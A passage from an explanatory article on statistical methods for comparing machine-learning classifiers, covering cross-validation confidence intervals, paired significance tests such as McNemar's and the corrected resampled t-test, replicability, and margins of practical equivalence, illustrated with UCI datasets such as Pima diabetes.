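The two papers disagree less than their advice suggests, because they estimate different quantities. Vanwinckelen and Blockeel wanted the accuracy of one model trained on all the rows, and they checked intervals. Eve and colleagues want the algorithm's accuracy at a given training size, and they measured how much steadier its estimate becomes with more splits. They compared the average score with the average true performance of the K models behind it, so their measured gain does not account for how much those models would change with a new dataset. Following their advice can therefore improve a researcher's estimate, but it does not justify an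 interval that keeps shrinking as splits are added.

Repeated splits also change which of two algorithms looks better when one of them sometimes fails. Eve and colleagues trained two language models, BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, on 3,000 reviews. XLM-RoBERTa scored higher on roughly 70% to 85% of single splits, but its training occasionally failed badly, and its average was slightly lower than BERT's. A single split put the two averages in the right order in 24% of runs, and 20 splits did so in 56%. An algorithm's average accuracy includes these failures, but a test on one split will often miss them.

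### Intervals that allow for shared rows

If the usual interval is too narrow, one solution is to measure how far cross-validation estimates actually fall from the truth. Bates and colleagues do this with nested cross-validation. With ten folds, it works as follows:

1. Set one fold aside and run nine-fold cross-validation on the other nine to get an estimate of the error rate.
2. Train a model on those nine folds together and test it on the fold that was set aside.
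3. Square the difference between the two error rates. Part of it comes from the small size of the tenth fold, so subtract an estimate of that part: the variance of the errors in the fold divided by the number of cases.
4. Repeat this for every fold and for many random divisions into folds, and average the results.

The average estimates the squared error of the cross-validation estimate of the model's accuracy. Its square root, after a small adjustment for sample size, replaces the standard error. The inner cross-validation doesn't use the fold set aside in step 1, so the fold provides an outside check that a single ordinary run lacks.

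Bates and colleagues tested 90% intervals, which should miss the true error 10% of the time. In their opening example, with 90 rows and 1,000 features, only four of which mattered, the ordinary cross-validation intervals missed 31% of the time. They would have had to be 1.6 times as wide to miss only 10% of the time. Bates and colleagues also drew small samples from two UCI datasets and used the remaining rows to find the true error. One dataset has radar and optical measurements of corn and oat fields, and the other, a regression task, has crime rates in American communities.

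| Data | Rows in sample | Ordinary intervals that missed (%) | Nested intervals that missed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 20 features, harder to classify | 100 | 18 | 8 |
| Simulated, 20 features, easier to classify | 100 | 14 | 5 |
| Crops, 174 features | 50 | 14 | 8 |
| Crops, 174 features | 100 | 12 | 9 |
| Crime rates, 99 features | 50 | 24 | 14 |
| Crime rates, 99 features | 100 | 17 | 9 |

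Nested cross-validation had a miss rate closer to 10% in nearly every row, though with 50 communities its intervals still missed too often. In the classification tasks, its intervals were 1.2 to 1.5 times as wide as the ordinary ones. The procedure needs about 1,000 times as many training runs as ordinary cross-validation. That took about ten seconds on a personal computer in the opening example, but it would be impractical for a large neural network. *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression* (2026) offers a faster calculation for penalized regression. *Confidence intervals for the Cox model test error from cross-validation* (2022) found that the ordinary intervals were also too narrow for models that predict survival times, and that the nested ones had the right coverage if the researchers repeated the procedure often enough.

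Most of these examples have far more features per row than a typical UCI table. Bates and colleagues expect ordinary intervals to do better when there are more rows per feature. In ordinary linear regression with ten rows per feature, these intervals missed about 1.5 times as often as they should. The Pima data have 96 rows per feature, the Cleveland heart data 23 and the Diagnostic breast cancer data 19. For a standard classifier on the Pima data, an interval from one round of cross-validation is probably close to correct.

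The widest comparison of interval methods is by Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error*. They tested 13 methods on 19 tabular problems, 18 of them simulated, including some from models of real datasets. For each combination of problem, sample size and algorithm, they normally generated 500 separate datasets and used 100,000 further rows to find the true error.

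With 100 and 500 rows, nested cross-validation and the conservative Z method both had very accurate coverage, and the nested cross-validation intervals were only slightly too wide. Nadeau and Bengio proposed the conservative Z method together with their corrected t-test. It divides the dataset in half at random, averages results over repeated splits within each half, and uses the difference between the two averages to estimate the variance. Because the halves share no rows, this difference includes noise that repeated splits of a single dataset miss. The variance estimate tends to be too high because each half has less data than the full dataset.

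A single 90/10 split also had reliable coverage, because each test case counts only once, but its intervals were much wider than those from cross-validation. Ten-fold cross-validation with the ordinary interval and Nadeau and Bengio's corrected method both passed a lenient first screening, which allowed coverage to fall short by up to ten percentage points on average. Dietterich's 5x2 method for comparing two algorithms, which uses five rounds of two-fold cross-validation, did noticeably worse. It trains on only half the rows, and with random forests its coverage started at 90% instead of 95% and fell further as the datasets grew.

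Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues measured how often each method's intervals covered the model's error and the algorithm's error, and average coverage was similar for the two. The distinction between these errors, which Bates and colleagues proved for linear regression, therefore often makes little difference to an interval's coverage. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues expect it to matter more for flexible methods such as random forests when there are many features.

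### What "±" can mean in a results table

Many results tables give a score as an average followed by "±" and a second number, which can mean several things. The next table shows that number under each common meaning for the running example, assuming 100 random 80/20 splits, an average of 76.6% and Nadeau and Bengio's approximation.

| Meaning of "±" | Result |
|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the 100 scores | 76.6 ± 3.2 |
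| Standard error, treating the splits as independent | 76.6 ± 0.3 |
| 95% interval from that standard error | 76.6 ± 0.6 |
| Standard error, allowing for shared rows | 76.6 ± 1.6 |
| 95% interval, allowing for shared rows | 76.6 ± 3.2 |

The standard deviation and the last interval agree only because a fifth of the rows are test cases. If a tenth were test cases and the standard deviation of the scores were still 3.4 points, the interval would be about ± 2.3 points.

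The number after "±" can also be a standard deviation across seeds on one fixed split, which leaves out the choice of rows altogether.

The small figures are legitimate when a researcher only wants to know how much the random division into folds affects a calculation. For example, *Correlated Random Coefficient Distributions in Linear Panel Models* (2026) divides the standard deviation across repeated rounds of cross-validation by the square root of the number of rounds. This measures how precisely the researchers know the dataset average, which they use to choose settings. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (2026) instead uses its standard error to estimate how much the results would vary if someone ran the same survey again with a new sample. The paper adds that nested cross-validation would need one fewer assumption but much more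 computation, and that its main claims don't depend on the exact coverage of its intervals.

For a stable algorithm, readers can check an unexplained "±" against the binomial standard error for the whole dataset, which is 1.5 points at 76.6% accuracy and 768 rows. A much smaller figure almost certainly reflects variation across splits or seeds, not uncertainty about accuracy on new patients. If a paper reports the standard deviation, the number of splits and the test fraction, readers can work out the other figures.

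## Testing the difference between two methods on one dataset

The figure after "±" applies to one method's score, but a claim that a new method is better depends on the difference between two scores, which has its own standard error. In the running example, the standard error is 3.4 points for the old method's accuracy and 3.3 for the new method's. If the researcher had tested them on two separate sets of 154 cases, the variances would add, and the standard error of the 1.95-point gain would be 4.7 points. Testing both methods on the same cases cuts that standard error almost in half.

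### Why a paired comparison is more precise

In a paired comparison, the researcher scores each test case +1 if only the new method is right, −1 if only the old method is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. The average of these scores is the gain in accuracy, so cases that are hard for both methods add nothing to it.

Let q be the fraction of cases on which exactly one method is right, and let d be the gain. The squared scores average q, so the variance for one case is q − d², and

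standard error of the gain = √((q − d²) / n).

Here q is 15/154 and d is 3/154, which again gives a standard error of 2.5 points. The 95% interval runs from −3.0 to +6.9 points, so the new method could plausibly be either worse or better than the old one. Getting the same precision from separate test sets would take about 550 cases for each method.

A common test for the difference between two proportions loses this advantage because it treats the two scores as if they came from separate test sets. Dietterich had used it in earlier work before pointing out that two scores from the same test set are not independent. Treating them as independent can hide a real difference. If the new method alone had been right on 12 cases and the old method alone on three, the unpaired test would give a p-value of 0.22, while a paired test would give 0.035.

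### McNemar's test on the running example

McNemar's test, a paired test for two trained models, treats their disagreements (the cases that exactly one of them gets right) as tosses of a fair coin. In the running example, the new method won nine of the 15 disagreements. A fair coin gives nine or more heads in 15 tosses with probability 9,949/32,768, or 0.30. The two-sided p-value is twice that, 0.61, because it also counts equally large leads for the old method. Chance alone could easily produce a gain of this size.

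When there are many disagreements, researchers often replace the exact coin-toss calculation with an approximation. They subtract 1 from the lead, square the result and divide by the number of disagreements. In the running example, this is (3 − 1)²/15, or 0.27. The value must exceed 3.84 for the p-value to fall below 0.05.

The exact version sets a minimum on the lead that can be significant. If one model wins all of five disagreements, the p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. If it wins all of six, the p-value is 2/64, or 0.031. A lead of fewer than six cases can therefore never reach 0.05, and when there are more disagreements, the lead has to be larger:

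| Disagreements | Smallest significant win | p-value | Gain on 154 cases (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | – | – |
| 6 | 6 to 0 | 0.031 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 9 to 1 | 0.021 | 5.2 |
| 15 | 12 to 3 | 0.035 | 5.8 |
| 20 | 15 to 5 | 0.041 | 6.5 |
| 30 | 21 to 9 | 0.043 | 7.8 |

Six cases make up even more of a smaller test set, 9.8 points on a fifth of the Cleveland heart data and 20 points on a fifth of Iris. With a single 80/20 split of the Pima data or any smaller dataset, a gain of one or two points cannot be significant by this test.

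### How many test cases a small gain needs

A gain that fails the test may still be real, because a small test set has little power. The number of cases needed for a given power follows from the standard error. A gain is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Observed gains vary around the true one, and 80% of them are higher than a point 0.84 standard errors below it. For 80% power, the true gain must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. When the gain is small, its standard error is close to √(q/n), and solving for n gives

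n ≈ 7.85 × q / d².

If the methods disagree on 10% of cases and the true gain is two points, the researcher needs 7.85 × 0.10 / 0.02², or about 1,960 test cases. The next table gives the number for other rates of disagreement.

| Cases on which the methods disagree (%) | Test cases for a 2-point gain | Test cases for a 1-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 980 | 3,900 |
| 10 | 1,960 | 7,850 |
| 20 | 3,900 | 15,700 |

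The Pima dataset has 768 rows, so a 20% test set has 154 cases. If the two methods disagree on 10% of those cases, McNemar's exact test would detect a true two-point gain in accuracy less than 10% of the time.

The table also shows why a small change to an existing algorithm can be easier to test than a completely new algorithm. A modified algorithm usually makes most of the same mistakes as the original, which keeps q low. This advantage is limited because q can never be smaller than the gain.

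### The t-test on repeated splits

McNemar's test compares two trained models, whereas papers usually make claims about learning algorithms. Dietterich noted two limits of using the test to support such claims. It uses one training set, so it does not measure how much the gain would change with other training rows or another seed. The models also learn from only part of the data, 614 of the 768 rows in the running example, so the researcher must assume that the gain would be similar if they were trained on all 768.

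Repeated splits seem to solve both problems, since each split has a new training set and every row gets used. In the resampled paired t-test, the researcher draws many random splits, trains both algorithms on each, and records the difference in accuracy every time. With K differences that have mean m and standard deviation s, the test statistic is

t = m / (s / √K).

In 1998, Dietterich described the resampled paired t test as the most popular test in the machine-learning literature. It usually uses 30 splits, with two thirds of the rows for training, according to *Resampled paired t test* in the documentation for mlxtend, a Python library. The documentation advises against using the test in practice.

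The denominator, s/√K, has the same flaw as the usual standard error of a single method's average, because it treats splits that share rows as independent. With enough splits, it becomes so small that even a chance advantage on the 768 rows looks significant.

*Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers drew samples of 100 to 2,000 rows from datasets of handwritten digits, brain measurements, forest types and metabolic pathways. They made two copies of each sample and scrambled the same fraction of labels in each, choosing the rows independently. They ran the same algorithm on both copies. Neither copy should have had an advantage, so a test at the 5% level should have given a significant difference at most 5% of the time.

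The experiments covered 420 combinations of dataset, sample size, noise level and tuning procedure. After one round of 10-fold cross-validation, the paired t-test had an average false positive rate of about 19%. After 30 rounds the rate was 77%, and it kept rising toward 100% with more rounds. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test did just as badly. It ranks the differences by size and checks whether the positive ones account for too much of the rank total, so it doesn't assume normally distributed data, but it still assumes independence.

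Pooling the predictions from all the folds and treating each row as a separate test case can make false positives more common, even though it would turn the Pima data into a test set of 768. When Zeng and colleagues entered individual rows instead of fold averages on the metabolic data, the false positive rate of the t-test after one round of cross-validation rose from 24% to 38%. McNemar's test on pooled predictions relies on the same assumption that the test cases are independent.

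### Dietterich's five tests

Dietterich's 1998 experiments had already shown that the resampled t-test is unreliable. He compared it with McNemar's test, the test for two proportions, a t-test on the differences from one round of 10-fold cross-validation, and a new test he called 5x2cv.

He began with simulated algorithms, giving each case in an artificial population one probability of error under algorithm A and another under algorithm B. A made more errors on one half of the population and B on the other, so their overall accuracy was identical. The simulation was deliberately hard for the tests, because any sample with slightly more cases from one half would make one algorithm look better. He then repeated the comparison with real algorithms and more realistic data, leaving out the resampled t-test because it had done so badly.

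| Test | Training runs per algorithm | False positives | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| McNemar's test | 1 | Low | Slightly below 5x2cv |
| Two proportions | 1 | Too many in some simulations | Low |
| Resampled t-test | Usually 30 | Far too many | Not measured |
| 10-fold cross-validation t-test | 10 | Somewhat too many | Highest |
| 5x2cv t-test | 10 | Acceptable | Slightly above McNemar's test |

The 5x2cv test works as follows:

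1. Divide the dataset at random into two halves. Train both algorithms on one half and test them on the other, then swap the halves. This gives two differences in accuracy.
2. Estimate the variance as half the square of the gap between the two differences.
3. Do this for five random divisions and average the five variances.
4. Divide the very first difference by the square root of that average. The result is significant at the 5% level if it is above 2.57 or below −2.57, the limits for a t distribution with five degrees of freedom.

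Because each round splits the data in half, its two training sets share no rows. Step 4 oddly uses a single difference instead of the average because, in Dietterich's early trials of the cross-validation t-test, the average over the folds was occasionally far off and produced large values of t by accident. He chose five rounds because the variance estimate was too noisy with fewer, and dependence between rounds seemed to cause problems with more.

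Dietterich recommended McNemar's test for algorithms that a researcher can train only once, and 5x2cv for those that can be trained ten times. Later researchers have been more critical of 5x2cv. It measures the gain from only one of its ten differences in accuracy and uses the other nine only to estimate noise. With 768 rows and methods that disagree on 10% of cases, that one difference, measured on half the data, has a standard error of 1.6 points from chance alone, so it would have to reach about 4.1 points to be significant. In Nadeau and Bengio's simulations, 5x2cv had less power than other tests even when the others used only 60% of the data.

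### The corrected resampled t-test

Nadeau and Bengio kept the repeated splits and repaired the variance. The ordinary test multiplies the variance of the J differences by 1/J. Their version adds the ratio of test size to training size, which stands in for the covariance between splits:

t = m / √((1/J + test size / training size) × s²).

Suppose a researcher runs 10x10 cross-validation and finds a mean gain of 1.5 points, with a standard deviation of 5 points across the 100 differences. That spread is plausible for folds of 77 cases if the methods give different predictions for about a fifth of them. The ordinary standard error is 5/√100, or 0.5 points, which gives t = 3.0 and a p-value of about 0.003. The corrected test replaces the factor 1/100 in the squared standard error with 1/100 + 1/9, or 0.121. The standard error is then 1.74 points, t is 0.86 and the p-value is about 0.39. The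 95% interval for the gain widens from between 0.5 and 2.5 points to between −2.0 and +5.0.

More rounds of cross-validation barely change the corrected result:

| Rounds of 10-fold cross-validation | Ordinary t | Corrected standard error (points) | Corrected t | Smallest significant gain, corrected (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 2.30 | 0.65 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 1.74 | 0.86 | 3.5 |
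| 100 | 9.5 | 1.67 | 0.90 | 3.3 |
| No limit | Grows without limit | 1.67 | 0.90 | 3.3 |

The standard error cannot fall below 5 × √(1/9), or 1.67 points, because increasing J shrinks only the 1/J term. If most of the variation comes from the test cases, s² is about q divided by the size of a fold. Multiplying by the ratio of test size to training size gives q divided by the number of training rows, here about 691. The floor is therefore about the standard error of a single paired comparison on 691 fresh test cases. A researcher needs more rows, or methods that disagree less often, to lower it.

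To check the correction, Nadeau and Bengio drew 500 samples of 300 rows each from the 20,000 in UCI's Letter Recognition dataset. They compared a classification tree with a nearest-neighbor method that they had weakened until the two were equally accurate. They called the uncorrected test's false positive rate "ridiculously high". In the corrected test's normal setting, with about ten times as much training data as test data, its false positive rate was usually on target or slightly low. Using more than 15 splits added little power. The correction requires no extra training runs and is available in the machine-learning toolkit Weka as the class `PairedCorrectedTTester`.

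The correction is still an approximation, and Zeng and colleagues found that it gives too many false positives when the correlation between splits is higher than the test fraction. In their main simulations, its false positive rate was clearly above 5% in 19% of scenarios with 5-fold cross-validation and in 44% with 10-fold, but the rate stayed under control in a second kind of simulation. A corrected p-value just below 0.05 is therefore weak evidence, although the corrected test was far more reliable than the ordinary one in both kinds of simulation.

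Their own proposal, SHARP, cross-validates separately within two random halves of the dataset, as Nadeau and Bengio's conservative Z method does. It repeats the division many times and estimates the correlation between the repetitions from the data, whereas the corrected t-test assumes a value. SHARP controlled false positives in nearly all of the 420 scenarios and matched or exceeded the power of the other valid tests. Its drawback on a small dataset is that each algorithm trains on less than half the rows. With 768 rows and 10-fold cross-validation, that is about 346, and an algorithm that is better with 346 rows may not be better with 768.

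### Verdicts that depend on the random partition

Two researchers can run the same test on the same dataset and reach opposite conclusions because they split the rows differently. Bouckaert and Frank (2004), in *Evaluating the replicability of significance tests for comparing learning algorithms*, argued that a test should be judged on its replicability as well as on its false positives and power. They called replicability low if the test's outcome depends strongly on how the data is randomly partitioned. According to *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, they were dissatisfied with the 5x2cv test and settled on the corrected resampled t-test.

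Bouckaert (2004), in *Estimating Replicability of Classifier Learning Experiments*, defined replicability as the probability that two runs of an experiment on the same data give the same verdict. If a random partition leads to "no difference" with probability p, two runs agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². This ranges from 50%, when p is 0.5, to 100%, when p is 0 or 1.

He generated 1,000 artificial datasets of 300 rows from each of four sources and compared naive Bayes with the decision-tree algorithm C4.5. In one source, the features carried no information about the class, so neither algorithm could be better. In the others, C4.5 was more accurate by an average of 2.8, 5.8 and 11.3 points. The next table gives results for Wilcoxon's test at the 5% level. The last column gives the lowest chance, across the four sources, that two runs agree.

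| Differences entered in the test | False positives (%) | Detected a 2.8-point gain (%) | Detected a 5.8-point gain (%) | Lowest agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 10 random splits | 14.8 | 27.9 | 48.0 | 67 |
| From one round of 10-fold cross-validation | 11.0 | 23.2 | 45.8 | 73 |
| All 100 from 10x10 cross-validation | 55.2 | 71.5 | 88.0 | 81 |
| 10 sorted averages from 10x10 cross-validation | 4.1 | 20.2 | 46.8 | 90 |

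The test that uses all 100 differences finds a difference 55% of the time when there is none, so the fact that it also finds many real differences is not a good reason to trust it. Its 81% agreement is not a good reason either, since two researchers can agree on a wrong answer.

The last row is Bouckaert's preferred scheme. He sorts the ten differences within each round from smallest to largest, then averages the smallest differences across the ten rounds, the second-smallest, and so on, to get ten values. This makes the average more stable without shrinking the spread between folds. With 300 rows, a t-test on these values had a false positive rate of 4.5% and detected the real 2.8-point gain in only 21% of datasets.

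Even this scheme gave inconsistent results on real data. Bouckaert compared naive Bayes, C4.5 and nearest neighbor in pairs on 27 UCI datasets, and ran the whole 10x10 procedure ten times for each pair with different random partitions. With the t-test, the verdict changed at least once in 11 of the 81 comparisons. On the Pima data, C4.5 and nearest neighbor differed significantly in four of the ten runs. At that rate, two researchers would reach the same verdict about half the time. On a Wisconsin breast cancer dataset, naive Bayes and C4.5 differed significantly in three of the ten runs.

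This measure covers only new partitions of the same rows. It is harder to tell whether a significant result would appear again in a new sample.

### Published tests that ignore the overlap

The uncorrected tests remain common. Zeng and colleagues found 1,875 studies in leading biomedical journals from June 2020 to June 2025 that used cross-validation to compare predictive performance. Of these, 1,008 did not clearly apply a test or report a confidence interval. Among the 210 that described a test on cross-validation results clearly enough to check, 204 (97%) used one that assumes independent folds, and four used the corrected resampled t-test. Studies in more selective journals, or with public data and code, did no better. The researchers acknowledged making the same mistake in their own earlier papers.

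*How Ensemble Learning Balances Accuracy and Overfitting* (Mohammad, 2025) is a recent example on small UCI-style tables. It compares single models with ensembles, which combine many models, on the Diagnostic breast cancer, heart disease and Pima datasets and a large set of card transactions. On the three medical sets, Mohammad ran cross-validation with up to five folds for each of five random seeds, then applied Wilcoxon tests to the paired scores across seeds and folds without allowing for shared data.

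| Dataset | Best method (%) | Runner-up (%) | Gain (points) | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, Diagnostic | Support vector machine, 97.2 | Logistic regression, 97.0 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Pima diabetes | Gradient boosting, 78.1 | Random forest, 77.6 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| Heart disease | XGBoost, 86.7 | Random forest, 85.9 | 0.8 | 0.007 |

Ignoring the overlap usually makes p-values too small, so it does not undermine the finding that the gains on the first two datasets are not significant. A valid test would most likely have found even less. (Mohammad also calls the leading breast cancer methods "statistically equivalent", which a non-significant result does not establish.)

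On the heart disease data, the paper presents a gain of 0.8 points as significant and says that such tests confirm its differences "are not due to random variation". With 25 scores from 5-fold cross-validation, the correction raises the variance factor from 1/25 to 1/25 + 1/4, which makes the standard error 2.7 times as large. A p-value of 0.007 corresponds to a gain of about 2.7 standard errors, so after the correction the gain is about one standard error and the p-value is about 0.3. These figures are rough because the calculation treats the Wilcoxon test as a t-test, but the evidence that XGBoost beats random forests on these data is weak.

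Mohammad also gives 30 as the largest possible value of the Wilcoxon statistic for five seeds and five folds, but 25 pairs allow a value of up to 325. Averaging the folds first would leave only five pairs, which cannot give a two-sided p-value below 0.0625. The reported 0.007 must therefore come from more than five pairs, which fits the paper's description of a test across both seeds and folds.

XGBoost's lead over logistic regression, 86.7% to 81.4%, is better supported. If the two methods disagreed on 15% of the cases, the standard error for 820 training rows would be at least 1.4 points, and the gain of 5.3 points is nearly four times that minimum. But this assumes 1,025 different patients, and the Cleveland file on UCI has only 303. If many of the rows are copies, the effective sample is much smaller, and the same patient could appear in both the training and test data.

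### Using training logs to narrow the interval

More training runs are expensive for large neural networks, so Huang (2026), in *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?*, tested a way to get narrower intervals from the same number of runs. A network that has an unusually high error early in training often ends up with a slightly lower accuracy. If so, part of the variation between runs is predictable, and a researcher can subtract it:

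adjusted accuracy = accuracy − θ × (early validation loss − its average).

Validation loss measures the network's error on held-back training data, and θ describes how strongly it predicts the final accuracy. If validation loss and final accuracy have a correlation of 0.4, the adjustment removes 0.4², or 16%, of the variance and makes the interval about 8% narrower. Huang estimated θ separately for each network design because a better design may also have a lower early loss, and a shared adjustment could remove part of the real difference. The adjustment changes only the standard error of the reported gain.

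Huang trained three designs on three image datasets, 50 times each, and compared the designs in pairs, for nine comparisons. With 50 runs per design, the adjustment narrowed the interval in eight comparisons, by 2% to 9%, and slightly widened it in the other. With only ten runs, it widened the interval in all nine, by up to 12%, because ten runs were too few to estimate θ well. Searching hundreds of logged statistics for the best predictor often added more noise than it removed, so Huang advises choosing the statistic in advance.

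The method helps little on small UCI datasets. It removes noise from training runs, but the uncertainty there comes mostly from the limited number of rows, and simple methods such as nearest neighbor produce no training log. Suppose that training added one point of noise to each model's accuracy in the running example. The standard error of the gain would be √(2.5² + 1² + 1²), or 2.9 points. Perfect predictions from the training logs would only reduce it to 2.5 points, still more than the gain of 1.95.

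## When a significant difference is too small or too fragile to matter

Researchers often use "significant" to mean three things at once: that two methods differ at all, that the difference is large enough to matter, and that it would appear again in a new experiment. A significance test directly addresses only the first. If two methods disagree on 10% of a million test cases and the new one is 0.1 points more accurate, the standard error of the gain is 0.03 points and the p-value is about 0.002. The 1.95-point gain in the running example is almost 20 times as large, but its p-value was 0.61.

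### How much an error rate changes on new data

One way to decide which gains are too small to matter is to measure how much a method's error rate changes when the data change. Wainer (2016), in *Comparison of 14 different families of classification algorithms on 115 binary datasets*, started with 121 UCI datasets that other researchers had put into a common format. He dropped the six with fewer than 100 rows and, where necessary, merged the classes of the others into two. He then split each dataset in half, tuned and trained every algorithm on one half, tested it on the other, and repeated this with the halves swapped. This gave each algorithm two error rates per dataset, measured on test sets with no rows in common.

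For the three best algorithms on each dataset, Wainer found a median difference of 1.12 points between the error rates on the two halves of the data. The median difference between the error rate that cross-validation predicted during tuning on one half and the error rate measured on the other was 1.34 points. He proposed using the smaller figure as a margin and treating any difference between algorithms below it as irrelevant in practice.

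Random forests, gradient boosting and a support vector machine with a radial kernel (a method that can draw curved boundaries between classes) ranked highest. The probability that two of these differed by less than 1.12 points was between 64% and 83%, depending on the pair. With half that margin, it was between 33% and 51%. Gradient boosting was significantly better than a support vector machine with a polynomial kernel (p = 0.02), but the probability that they differed by less than 1.12 points was still 72%.

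As an independent check, Wainer looked at a contest to distinguish photographs of cats and dogs, which scored entries on a public test set and a private one. For the top 50 entries, the median difference between the two scores was 0.68 points. He acknowledged that he had no theoretical basis for the margin and that it applies to other data only if the 115 datasets are typical.

The margin also depends on dataset size. If a dataset of 768 rows is split in half, an algorithm with 76.6% accuracy should have a median difference of about 2.1 points between the halves from binomial variation alone. With millions of rows, that difference would nearly vanish, but a tiny gain would be no more useful. Both methods are also tested on the same sample, so a method that is truly one point better should still lead by about one point on average. Wainer's figure is a good guide to how far a published score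 will move on new data, but it does not show that a one-point gain has no value.

### Comparison with a margin of practical equivalence

Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2017), in *Time for a Change*, build a margin into the comparison. They use Bayesian statistics, which describes an unknown quantity, such as the true gain, with a probability distribution. They choose a prior distribution before seeing the data, then update it with the data to get a posterior distribution.

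For cross-validation on one dataset, they choose a prior that gives a simple posterior: a t distribution centered on the observed mean gain, with the standard error from Nadeau and Bengio's correction. They set the margin of practical equivalence at one point and divide the posterior into three parts:

- the probability that the new method is better by more than one point
- the probability that the two methods are within one point of each other
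- the probability that the old method is better by more than one point

If one of these probabilities exceeds 95%, they accept the corresponding conclusion. Otherwise they make no decision. The 95% limit follows from assuming that a wrong conclusion is 20 times as bad as making no decision.

In the earlier 10x10 cross-validation example, the mean gain was 1.5 points and the corrected standard error was 1.74. This gives a 61% chance that the new method is better by more than a point, a 31% chance that the two methods are within a point of each other, and an 8% chance that the new method is worse by more than a point. None of these probabilities is high enough to support a decision.

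Benavoli and colleagues compared naive Bayes with AODE, which relaxes naive Bayes's independence assumption. They ran 10x10 cross-validation on 54 datasets, then did the same for all ten pairs of five algorithms, which gave 540 comparisons.

| Comparisons | Result of corrected t-test | Number | Differ by more than one point | Practically equivalent | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes and AODE | Significant | 19 | 14 | 1 | 4 |
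| Naive Bayes and AODE | Not significant | 35 | 0 | 6 | 29 |
| All ten pairs | Significant | 199 | 142 | 6 | 51 |
| All ten pairs | Not significant | 341 | 0 | 74 | 267 |

Of the 199 significant differences, 71% were also large enough to matter by the one-point standard. In the only naive Bayes comparison that was both significant and practically equivalent, AODE led by 0.21 points, with a p-value of 0.048. The analysis also found 74 cases of practical equivalence among the non-significant results, which an ordinary significance test cannot show. Most of the non-significant comparisons remained undecided because the datasets had too little information.

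Equivalence is hard to establish on a small dataset such as Pima. AODE scored 0.15 points higher than naive Bayes there, with a p-value of 0.78. These figures imply a 92% probability that the two methods are within a point of each other, just short of the required 95%. The probability is that high only because the two methods make nearly the same predictions. With 768 rows and 10x10 cross-validation, two methods with equal scores can reach 95% only if they disagree on fewer than about 2% of cases.

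The margin also changed the conclusions drawn from all 54 datasets together. A rank test gave a p-value of about 0.000001 for AODE's advantage over naive Bayes, and the Bayesian analysis without a margin found that AODE was almost certainly better. With the margin, the probability that AODE was better by enough to matter fell to 90%, or 72% in a more detailed model that also allowed for the noise within each dataset. C4.5 and a variant that adds branches to the finished tree also differed significantly, but the probability that they were practically equivalent was essentially 100%.

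Because of the choice of prior, the posterior for one dataset has the same shape as the distribution in the corrected t-test. The Bayesian version therefore differs mainly in using a margin, and a researcher could get a similar verdict by checking whether a corrected confidence interval lies inside that margin. Like the corrected t-test, the Bayesian version gives overconfident probabilities when the correction underestimates the dependence between splits.

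### Who sets the margin, and when one point matters

Benavoli and colleagues call one point a reasonable margin for classification and add that other fields may need a different value. The researcher who wants to publish the method usually chooses the margin. Choosing it after seeing the results can make almost any gain look important, for example by setting a margin of 0.5 points after seeing a gain of 0.8, so the researcher has to choose it beforehand.

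The importance of a one-point gain also depends on how accurate the methods already are and how often they will be used. Going from 76% to 77% on the Pima data removes one error in 24, while going from 97% to 98% on the Diagnostic breast cancer data removes one in three. In a program that classifies 100,000 scans a year, one point means 1,000 more correct answers a year. Accuracy also counts a missed cancer and a false alarm equally, although a hospital would not consider them equally serious.

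Small gains can also add up. Five successive improvements of 0.9 points would each fall within a one-point margin but total 4.5 points. A sensible margin therefore depends on how serious errors are where the method will be used. UCI benchmark papers are seldom written with a particular use in mind, so their one-point margin is a convention, like the 0.05 threshold for p-values.

### The chance that a significant result repeats

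Bouckaert measured whether a test reaches the same conclusion when the same rows are partitioned differently. Berrar (2024), in *Estimating the Replication Probability of Significant Classification Benchmark Experiments*, asks whether it reaches the same conclusion on new data. He defines a replication as an exact repeat of the experiment on new random samples from the same population, with the same algorithms, sample sizes, splitting procedure and test. The replication succeeds if the result is again significant and the same method wins.

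The probability that a second experiment will also detect the difference is the power of the experiment, just as it was for the first. The first p-value doesn't change this probability, but it gives some indication of its size. In the earlier example, McNemar's test had less than a 10% chance of detecting a true two-point gain, so a researcher who found a significant result would repeat it less than one time in ten.

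Berrar estimates the chance that a repeat experiment would also be significant by assuming that the true gain, which is unknown, equals the observed one. Under this assumption, a result that only just reached significance has about a 50% chance of being repeated. In his example of two classifiers compared on 44 UCI datasets, a result with p = 0.01 has about a 75% chance. He also describes a 1986 survey of 70 academic psychologists on a similar question, in which 60% thought that p = 0.01 meant a 99% chance.

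He recommends a threshold of about 0.003 for a 95% chance of repeating a result, but the right threshold depends on the test. The next table applies his reasoning to two tests. The first is the corrected t-test on one round of 10-fold cross-validation. The second is a test whose statistic follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, which is roughly true of McNemar's test when there are many disagreements.

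| First p-value | Chance of repeating, 10-fold corrected t-test (%) | Chance of repeating, normal distribution (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 52 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 82 | 73 |
| 0.003 | 95 | 84 |
| 0.0003 | Over 99 | 95 |

The t-test has higher percentages because, with only ten folds, it needs a much larger observed gain to reach the same p-value. For both tests, p = 0.05 means about an even chance, but the 0.003 threshold does not apply to every design.

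Berrar checked his formulas on simulated data, where he could repeat each experiment 1,000 times. In one study, he compared a support vector machine with a random forest by 10-fold cross-validation on 1,000 rows. Adding features favored the support vector machine, so he could increase the difference gradually. With 11 features, the average result corresponded to p = 0.05. The formula predicted that 52% of repeats would be significant, and 45% were. With 24 features, the average result corresponded to p = 0.0025, and the predicted and observed rates were both 96%.

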